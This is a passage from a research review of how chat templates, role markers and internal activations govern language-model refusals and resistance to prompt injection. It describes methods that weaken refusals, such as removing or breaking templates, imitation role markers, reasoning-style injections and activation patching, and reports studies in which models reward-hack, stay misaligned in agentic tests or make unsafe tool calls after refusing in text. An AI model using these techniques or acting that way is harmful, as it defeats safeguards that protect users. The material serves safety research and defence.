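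Adding a character to Vicuna's template raised the rate of harmful replies only when the character came after the assistant header, where it is also a one-token prefill. A space at the start of the template, before the request or directly after it left the rate at the normal 3%, and replacing the single spaces between the template's parts with double spaces or line breaks did not raise it either. The result is therefore better evidence that refusals depend on the first token of the reply than that they depend on an exact copy of the template. The template swaps also support this reading. With the space added, every model gave harmful replies most often in its correct template, which is not what we would expect if template errors simply added up.

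### Newer models

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* contains a more recent version of the missing-marker test. Its main subject is further training, but it also reports results for three small models before that training. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as scored by the benchmark's own judge model:

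| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| No sequence or turn boundaries | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| No role markers | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama behaves much like its predecessor, and its rate nearly triples when everything but the request is removed. Gemma's rate hardly changes. A second, nearly identical test of Gemma without control tokens gave 17.8% instead of 14.5%, so differences of about three points probably mean little.

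More surprisingly, Qwen did worse without role markers than with no template at all, so a partly broken template can evidently be more dangerous than a missing one. Testers therefore can't treat the bare request as the worst case and skip the formats in between. Perhaps the remaining markers are enough to make the model answer competently but not enough to trigger its refusals, though the experiment doesn't test that.

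These models date from 2024, so results from them don't establish how a current model would respond to a missing template. There is good evidence that current models still learn accidental links between format and behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool to search for such links and applied it to Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. They found, for instance, that a particular question format can lead a model to reject true facts. This is a failure of accuracy rather than refusal, but it makes it less likely that developers have removed format dependence in general.

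### From markers to whole formats

Many current models work as agents that call tools, run code and carry out tasks over many steps. An agent's input can differ from an ordinary chat in almost every respect, even when the software applies the template correctly. Safety training that relies on chat-like examples might therefore not generalize to agentic work.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The models in the study had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly, and had also become more broadly misaligned. RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the training had worked. But misalignment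 persisted in agentic tests, with up to 70% of the original effect remaining on some of them.

In Jiang and colleagues' template test, the model fails to refuse a harmful request, whereas in the Anthropic study it misbehaves without being asked, because earlier training taught it to. The agentic tests also change the task, the length of the interaction and the actions available, so a mismatch in format is only one of several possible causes.

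Dubiński and colleagues' experiments separate some of these causes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat data and insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. The chat template was the same in both cases, so a model's behavior can depend on the layout of a task even when the template's markers don't change.

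Subject matter can have the same effect. In another experiment, the training data contained poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for everything else. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip. So the gap between chat and agentic tests may reflect any feature, not only format, that distinguishes the situations where the model learned bad behaviour from those where later training corrected it.

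The experiment that most closely matched Anthropic's training sequence found a much weaker effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Misaligned answers under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the prompt but still very low. Chat training transferred quite well to a coding layout in that experiment, but much less well to real agentic tasks in Anthropic's. The two phenomena are most likely related but not identical. In both, training changes behaviour most on inputs that resemble the training data, but it may fail to transfer to prompts with a missing header and to new kinds of task for different reasons.

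### The same request with tools available

Tests with tools come closer to holding the request fixed. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another gave the model tools, such as one for making bank transfers. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as proceeding without authorisation. The third column below shows their main measure, and the fourth is calculated from their overall rates of unsafe calls.

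| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For Llama and Gemma, a refusal in chat is a fairly useful sign of safer tool use, since unsafe calls are about half as common after one. For Qwen, it is almost no use. Command R looks safest only because it seldom calls tools. It made a call on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal for every model, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen.

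Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design changes the wording along with the tools. The chat versions never mention tools, while the tool versions name particular ones, which may make a harmful request read more like a routine instruction. Their results show that a model's refusals in chat poorly predict its actions as an agent, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the format.

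A model can even refuse a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same reply. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in all six models tested and counted 219 such cases under system prompts that stressed safety. A difference in input can't explain these cases, because the text and the tool call respond to the same input. Training seems to have attached refusal more firmly to the text than to the tool call.

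The two are not wholly separate, though. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a web address and a tool for reading the page. The models called the tool on at least 95% of requests to summarise the page, but on 8% to 90% of harmful requests with the same address, depending on the model. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests. Those calls may have done no harm, because the tool could only read a page and the model still refused the request.

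Nawal and colleagues also fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no examples of tool use. In the three cases where the model could still use tools for harmless requests, it made fewer harmful calls after this training, but still made some. Refusal training in one format therefore partly carries over to another, much as Llama 3's refusals did to ChatML. A cleaner test of the format's own effect would count refusals of the same requests with and without tool descriptions, changing nothing else.

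## Testing whether the model reads role markers

An agent that opens a web page receives the page's text in the same sequence of tokens as its user's instructions. If the page contains a command, the agent should treat it as information and not carry it out. Security researchers call such a planted command a prompt injection. Developers train models to resist prompt injections by giving system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool outputs. This ranking only helps if the model can tell where each piece of text came from.

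The chat template marks the role of each message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model can identify the role with a very simple rule, by looking back to the most recent control token and reading the role name after it. The rule is also secure, because a control token typed into a message or a web page turns into ordinary text. But in training, other cues usually indicate the same role. Users tend to write short requests, tools often return structured data, and the system message comes first. A model that relied on these cues could do almost as well in training as one that read the markers. The difference matters when the cues conflict with the markers, which is the situation an attacker creates.

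### Harmless training, hostile tests

A model can resist known injections without reading role markers. Security training usually puts the attacks in the user's message, so the model may learn only what attacks look like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data of this kind and then inserted an instruction to ignore its constraints. The model refused 99.8% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, where the model should have obeyed it. Before the fine-tuning, it refused 100% and 74% of the time. Security training had made the model less sensitive to role, but it would have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary injection test.

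Their main experiment therefore kept attacks out of the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's message could be either material for the system's task or a request of its own. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user asks what if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical". The tests then used real attacks on a password checker. This table gives the share of attacks that the model resisted:

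| Attack set | Before training | Harmless examples | With swapped examples added | Harmless examples and position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Despite the better results in the second column, Wang and colleagues noticed that the model still obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, a type of task that resembled the system instructions in its training data. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's outputs hardly changed, so it had apparently learned to obey instructions based on the type of task rather than the sender. Adding swapped examples to the training data produced the large gains in the third column.

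The model also relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. A few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", made it much easier to attack when they came before the key instruction in the system message, but had less effect after it. In a simplified version of the attack, the first insertions cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. To separate distance from meaning, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens instead, and in another test they changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the text. Both changes gradually weakened the system message's influence on the model. The test with position numbers is especially convincing because the text and the markers stayed the same.

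Training on examples with filler before the instruction also reduced this problem. Wang and colleagues argue that such repairs never end, since each one removes only a shortcut that somebody has already found. Their own results fit this argument, because the swapped examples made the type of task useless as a cue, but closeness to the start still worked as one in training. Patching can be worthwhile, as it raised resistance to extraction attacks from 33% to 96%, but a developer can't tell from a high score how many shortcuts are left.

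### Changing the position numbers

Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers are too weak a signal. Pretrained models are very good at picking out the first tokens of a text, but they saw few role markers during pretraining. Training the vectors that represent the markers inside the model made little difference, and none of Llama's four scores moved by more than three points.

They then put a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's section. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token would normally be at k + 1. They moved it to k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512, and kept the order within each section. The gap shifts the position of every user token, and an attacker can't remove it by writing different text.

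The last column of the table shows the results with the original training data. For Llama, resistance to extraction nearly doubled, but resistance to hijacking barely changed, and one score fell by five points. Gemma 2 9B gained 22 points on extraction and 13 on hijacking. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only slightly, from 98% to 96% or 97%, and its outputs differed from the original model's no more than they did under normal fine-tuning.

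On every attack set, the swapped examples helped Llama at least as much as the gap did, and usually more. With swapped examples in the training data, both gap sizes beat normal fine-tuning on all four sets. However, the gap gives the model a better positional cue and doesn't teach it to read the role markers. The experiments also covered only a system message followed by a user message. A long conversation with alternating roles would need a more complicated numbering scheme.

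### Reading roles from the model's activations

A model that obeys a planted command may have mistaken its source, or may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to separate these explanations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. For each model, they wrapped 250 passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A probe learned to predict the role from the activations at each token of the passage. The passages were identical across roles, and random filler evened out their positions, so the probe could only use the effects of the markers to tell the roles apart.

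Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In a larger test on four open models, they put real users' messages inside tool markers. The probes still assigned "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and never assigned "tool" more than 20%. Although the probes had learned only from markers, they responded mostly to how the text sounded.

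Ye and colleagues' attack puts text that imitates the model's own reasoning into a user message or a tool output. As a control, they had another model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose, keeping the argument and the role markers the same. Average attack success across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument seems to matter little, because absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

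The rewriting control is strong evidence that style affects behaviour, but it can't measure the effect of the role markers because they never change. Measuring that would require putting the same text once in real reasoning markers and once in a user message, and counting how often the model complies in each case. Ye and colleagues varied the markers in this way for their probe readings, but not for their attacks.

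The probe readings may also understate the markers' effect, because a sizeable change in the activations can make little difference to a probability that is already close to 100%. In gpt-oss-20b, moving users' text into tool markers lowered the average probability of "user" from 99.7% to 87.6%, which means the odds fell from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Odds calculated from averages are rough, and in the other three models they fell by a factor of only about two or less.

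A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained three kinds of probe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would follow the system or the user. All were fairly accurate, but they relied on very different directions in the model's activations. Pushing the activations along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system from 13% to only 16%, while pushing them along a different direction raised it to 53%. The layer matters too. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, could tell from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B whether a user had authorised a command or merely quoted it. Swapping the component of the activations that carried this distinction between prompts changed the model's choice of tool 82% to 98% of the time in layers 18 to 22,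 but never in layers 8 to 16.

Ye and colleagues' probe readings at least predict behaviour. Across 1,000 attempted injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least resemblance to a user to 70% where it measured the most. The relationship held after they controlled for each injection's claimed role.

### One cue among several

Both studies found that the position of a text affects which role the model assigns to it. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens into a text, their probe gave it only about a 5% probability of being a system message, while unmarked text at the beginning came close to 100%. Models clearly rely a lot on cues other than markers. Later experiments suggest, however, that Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that the boundaries between roles dissolve inside the model.

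Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content, and others had neutral text with imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Ye and colleagues found that style dominated in four open models, but these results show that it doesn't dominate in every model. A model that depends heavily on structure can still be insecure because it accepts imitation markers.

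This may have the same cause as a result from the template tests, where Llama 3 kept refusing under a foreign template whose markers it received as ordinary text. A model that treats anything that looks like a marker as a marker can keep refusing when an engineer installs the wrong template, but an attacker can exploit the same behavior by writing fake markers into a web page.

Edelman and colleagues also have direct evidence for the argument about endless patching. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B against misleading content, it did very well on new examples of that kind but improved only slightly on a few types of imitation marker. Training against imitation markers didn't help at all with misleading content. They saw a small model, trained from scratch, switch from relying on content to relying on structure after it was trained against misleading content, but it didn't distinguish real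 markers from fake ones.

Other studies keep the text the same and change its role. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models two conflicting instructions, either split between the system and user messages or together in one user message. Gemma 4 31B followed the first instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came in the system message, but Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. If models ignored the markers, both differences would be near zero.

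Llama's result may reflect the boundary between messages more than the role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models from other families. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. The role also mattered. When an operator's policy came last, gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of decided conflicts if it was in a developer message, and in 54% to 63% if it was labelled text in a user message. When the policy came first in tasks with tools or files, putting it in the system or developer message made every model less likely to follow it, perhaps partly because that message also contains the tool descriptions.

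### Why removing the markers still weakens refusal

Models refuse much less often once the control tokens are removed, even if they can recognise a user from style. Both can be true because deleting a cue tests whether the model needs it, while contradicting a cue tests whether it outweighs the others. A model may need the markers to refuse reliably and still follow style when the two disagree.

Deleting the template also removes the assistant header, where safety-related signals seem to be concentrated. Without the template, a model could still represent a harmful request as a user's words but fail to refuse it, because the cue that normally comes before its refusals is missing. Measuring both probe readings and refusals on the same requests, with and without markers, would test this explanation.

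### Marking the role in every token

A marker appears only at the edge of a message, so the model has to carry the information forward to every token inside it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) proposed putting the role into each token directly. A model normally converts a token x into a vector E(x). The method adds a second vector that depends only on the role r:

E(x, r) = E(x) + S(r).

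The model learns S during training, and the software supplies r. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another learned vector for each role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines such vectors with new markers for five levels of authority.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens instead of adding to them. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), while instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

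They fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks, then measured how well each obeyed a stray command placed in its instructions while ignoring the same command placed in its data. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had only special markers and an explanatory prompt. Usefulness stayed about the same, apart from a drop on one of two measures for Mistral 7B. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45% to 36% on another, but didn't change on a third.

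Zverev and colleagues also tested causation, which the probe studies of role markers did not. They kept the text of the planted commands the same but gave them the vectors used for instructions, and the model carried them out almost twice as often. The model was therefore using the role information. The tests covered only single exchanges with two roles, so they don't show how the method would work in a long agentic task.

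Adding a role label to every token doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In the same experiments, models with an added role vector resisted injections barely better on average than models with markers alone. Probes could perfectly separate instructions from data in the first layer of the models with the added vector, but that advantage had largely disappeared in later layers. Edelman and colleagues add that the work on role vectors and position gaps did not test imitation markers, the attack that still worked after Qwen3.5 had learned to resist misleading content.

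## Locating the refusal decision inside the model

To find out whether models settle on a refusal while processing the template's own tokens, researchers have to measure or change the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Behavioural tests can't show this.

### Probes and patches

The simplest kind of probe needs only two averages. Researchers record the activations at one position for many harmless requests and for many harmful ones, then subtract:

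d = mean(harmless) − mean(harmful).

For a new request with activations x, the score x · d is high if the request resembles the harmless ones and low if it resembles the harmful ones. As with the probes for roles, even a score that separates the two groups well doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two requests, save some activations from one run, and copy them over the matching activations in the other. Suppose a harmful request scores −10 on the probe above and a harmless one scores +10. If patching one part of the model with activations from the harmless run raises the harmful request's score to +6, that part accounts for 16 of the 20 points between the two requests, or 80% of the difference.

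### Where the model looks before it replies

Leong and colleagues used both methods on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with harmless requests of the same length in tokens. Matching the lengths mattered because they were measuring attention. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, so a longer request could get more of that weight just by having more tokens.

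The researchers summed each head's attention weights on the request and on the template region at the last token before the reply, then compared harmful requests with harmless ones. When the request was harmful, attention tended to shift from the request to the template region. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the role name "assistant" when the request was harmful. Averaged over all of that model's heads, attention to the request was 5 percentage points lower for harmful requests, and attention to the template region was 4.5 points higher.

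In Llama 2, by contrast, attention to the request fell by 17.8 points, but the template region gained only 2.5, while 15 points went to the first token of the text. Attention heads often put their weight on that token when they are contributing nothing, so Llama 2 seems mostly to have stopped attending to the request.

The attention shift is weak evidence about where the model decides whether to refuse. A model needs the word "tea" from the request to begin an answer about tea, but a stock refusal needs no details from the request. So attention would probably move away from the request even if the model had made the decision somewhere else.

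### Swapping one region at a time

The patching experiment gives more direct evidence of cause. Leong and colleagues built a compliance probe from the last layer's activations at the last template token. It separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average. They then replaced the information that attention heads copy from one region with the matching information from a harmless request, and left the other region unchanged. They didn't patch the last template token because the probe uses its activations.

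Patching the template region in a small number of important attention heads changed the compliance score substantially. Patching the request changed it much less, and in most models a large gap remained no matter how many heads were patched. At the last token, these models therefore get their information about harm mostly from the template tokens before it.

Those tokens never change, so the evidence they carry must come from the request. The experiment identifies the last step of the route but provides little information about where the model first detects that a request is harmful.

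That experiment also measured a probe score rather than a reply. A further test examined replies by patching the template region the whole time the model was writing, with the harmful request left intact. The models then complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreak methods, or more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted some of the jailbreaks well but complied when patched. The researchers tuned the share of patched heads for each model, from 10% to 90%, so the intervention wasn't always small.

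Patching the template region can transfer the harmless request's subject as well as its harmlessness. In one case, Llama 3 8B answered a request for advice on bullying a child by opening with "A simple math problem!", apparently because of the subject of the harmless request, and then giving the advice. The model still used the harmful request to produce the advice, but the template region determined how the reply began.

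### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Leong and colleagues then placed probes at every layer and template position of Llama 3 8B and ran jailbreak attempts through it. They counted an activation as harmful if it fell on the harmful side of the midpoint between the two averages.

When an attack failed, the share of harmful readings at the last few template tokens began low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and ended near the level for plain harmful requests. When an attack succeeded, the share rose only a little and was lower than normal at every template position. Leong and colleagues conclude that successful attacks keep information about harm from accumulating in the template region.

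A low probe reading during a successful attack might instead mean only that the model was about to comply. Models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained on these two groups can't distinguish a signal that the request is harmful from a signal that the model is about to refuse.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template.

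When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the template were closer to those for other requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations reflect harmfulness at the end of the request, and at the end of the template they reflect whether the model will refuse. This suggests that Leong and colleagues' harmfulness probes, which they placed in the template region, largely detected refusal.

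Zhao and colleagues also took a direction from each position and steered the model by adding that direction to its activations as it ran. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, though, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

To find out what each direction does, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so they conclude that this direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

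The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the directions differ, but the unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" for a plainly harmful request. If the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever it is asked, we can't tell from a "No" what has happened to its judgement. In the comments on an online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words that carry the meaning of refusal.

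*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that an attack might damage the model's representation of harm, or leave it intact and disrupt only how the model uses it. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, but a developer whose model has failed a safety test needs to know which one occurred to choose the right fix. The model needs more or better safety data if the representation is damaged, and a repair to the link between that representation and refusal if it is intact.

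Both kinds of failure seem to occur. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks of three types:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal, end of request | Refusal signal, template region | Both signals, early in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
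| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The reworded requests are hard to explain simply, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was present. The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues took these readings at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly unrelated, but around layer 12 they largely coincide. Leong and colleagues found that patches to the template region had most of their effect in the middle layers. The model may represent harm and refusal in nearly the same way at first and separate them only in later layers.

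### In the middle of a harmful reply

The last column of the table suggests that a model can recognize harmful content while writing it. Zhang and colleagues, whose long prefills had nearly eliminated refusals, looked for this signal much further into the reply. They took about 33,000 replies, a third of them harmful, and cut each to 500 tokens. At every 25th token, they temporarily inserted an assistant header and recorded the activations there. For comparison, they also recorded the activations at the last token of the reply itself. They trained a linear probe on each set of activations and tested it on replies not used in training.

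Probes on the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate in models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, among others. Probes on the last generated token did substantially worse at every layer. The gap grew with depth. Right after the prompt, neither method separated harmful from harmless conversations well. As the reply went on, the two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart from the header's activations and harder to tell apart from those of the last generated token.

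They compared several tokens to insert in Llama 3.1 8B:

- The role name "assistant", read inside the full header, often gave the clearest signal, and sometimes beat the header's final token.
- A single piece of the header, such as the end-of-turn marker or the word "assistant" alone, worked far better than an ordinary line break.
- Every header token gave a much clearer signal than the last generated token.

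The exact point of measurement inside a layer mattered little. In Gemma 2 9B, all six points tested gave over 96% accuracy across a wide range of middle layers.

The 99.5% figure may be somewhat inflated. All the harmful replies came from one jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from two public collections, so a probe could do well by recognising the author. That can't easily explain the gap between the header and the last generated token, because both probes saw the same texts. It also can't fully explain the header probe's results, since that probe worked on harmful replies that the tested models wrote themselves under jailbreaks. On Gemma 2 9B, it missed only 2% of these attacks and flagged 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest.

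The reply's own tokens also contain a signal of harmfulness. Leong and colleagues found that template-region probes from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B could detect harmful replies fairly accurately over the first 50 tokens, and Chua and colleagues got a clear signal by averaging over the first 32. The activations at any single token presumably serve mostly to predict the next one. The header seems to collect evidence that is spread thinly over the reply.

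Zhang and colleagues also show directly that a model can contain a signal of harmfulness and still not refuse. Re-inserting the header often failed to make a DeepSeek model refuse, even though the probe on the same header still detected nearly all the harmful replies.

### At the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models also have fixed template tokens that close the reasoning before the answer begins. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, such as small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's refusal score rose to a level comparable to that of well-aligned models, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped abruptly at the closing tokens. Phi-4 and the reasoning version of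 Qwen3, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues interpret this as an intention to refuse that something suppresses at the last moment. But in the middle of the reasoning, their probe too may have been detecting harmfulness, because its refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat. If the closing tokens instead reflect the coming answer, as Zhao and colleagues found for the template region, the score would drop in any model about to comply, even if it had never intended to refuse.

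Yin and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They scored each attention head by how far its output at the drop pushed the probe towards or away from refusal, then switched off the heads that pushed hardest against it. Removing 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers from roughly 20–40% to below 10%, so some heads evidently do work against refusal at this point. However, both of their measures used harmful requests, so the altered models may simply have become more likely to refuse any request. They also warn that removing heads can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

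The outcome can also take shape in the written reasoning, before the closing tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses a behavioural method to find where this happens. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, let the model finish ten times from there, and tracked how often it refused. They chose requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, but where it almost always did the same thing once a full chain of reasoning was fixed. For these requests, the written reasoning had largely determined the outcome before the closing tokens.

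### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Together, the studies make it likely that a model's activations can differ reliably between harmful and harmless text without the model acting on that difference. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* found this difference before the reply begins, with probes that were up to 99% accurate even when the model went on to comply.

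High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks because the model may ignore the information the probe detects. The probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Harmfulness probes have this problem: in *False Sense of Security* (2025), they were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

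Experiments on other properties show that what a probe reads can differ from what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6%, and removing random ones changed it in 1%. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a direction in a small Qwen model predicted significantly better than chance whether the model would give in to a user, but removing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour.

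The evidence for the template region mostly withstands this objection, because Leong and colleagues changed what models wrote by patching that region. The evidence for the mid-reply signal is less complete. Inserting a header restores refusals in well-aligned models, but it also begins a new turn, so the refusals may not depend on the direction the probe found. Steering along that direction, or removing it, while the header is in place would show whether they do.

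Even a successful intervention may identify only the last stage of a decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that decline factual questions they can't answer. Pushing the activations along a refusal direction made almost every reply to questions the model got wrong open with refusal words, but only a third of the replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. The study concludes that the direction shows where the model records its commitment to refuse, not which circuitry computes it. The template region may well also record the decision rather than compute it, which would fit the evidence that much of a model's safety lies in the opening words of its replies.

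### Whether any decision would appear in the same place

The model starts its reply from the last template token, so any features of the reply that are already determined, such as its safety, language or length, must be available there. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tested whether probes at this point can predict features of the whole reply, including its length. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, found that probes could predict the reply's length from the activations at its first token. This makes it much less surprising to find the refusal decision in the template region.

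The template region may be important mainly because its tokens come after the request and have no content of their own. One of Leong and colleagues' own results supports this view. They added a quotation mark to the end of a harmful request to Gemma 2 2B, and patching showed that the mark carried the safety signal much as the template tokens did. This was a single example, but it fits other evidence that models store summaries in punctuation.

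Leong and colleagues' evidence goes a little beyond what the architecture guarantees. They left the last token unpatched, so the model could have detected the harm directly from the request at that point, but mostly it didn't. Their evidence lacks a comparison with another decision. Researchers could pair requests that call for a reply in English with ones that call for French, and patch each region in turn. If the template region controlled the choice of language just as strongly, its control over refusal would be an example of how chat models plan replies in general.

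That would change the explanation but not remove the weakness. If the evidence of harm reaches the reply through a few tokens, an attack that disturbs those tokens can prevent a refusal, even if they also carry other information. It would matter for repairs, though, because a developer who tried to move safety out of the template region might be working against the way the model organises every reply.

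### How far the findings extend

The patching results come from six small models released in 2024 or earlier. Leong and colleagues claim to have shown that the dependence exists in real models, not that every aligned model has it, and they suggest that different training data or methods might avoid it. Zhang and colleagues' probes cover more families and reach gpt-oss-120b, but they show only where a signal is readable, which is a weaker claim. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal has perhaps the broadest support, since Chua and colleagues reproduced it in five model families. Some models show no drop at the end of their reasoning, so at least one of these patterns depends on how developers trained the model.

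Locating the refusal decision can't establish that safety is a thin layer on top of a model whose behavior would otherwise not depend on whether a request is harmful. A skill can be thoroughly integrated into a model even if its result passes through a few tokens at the end, as the example of reply length suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats accounts like the thin-layer one as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

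There is also some evidence that models represent harmfulness before they learn to refuse. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory report on an open model, extracted harmfulness directions from checkpoints saved during training. Directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, but only modestly, while those from any checkpoint after pretraining were much more effective.

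## Why training produces this dependence

Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on refusals of that length gives a model hundreds of tokens to learn from, so it is odd that so much of the resulting safety depends on the first few.

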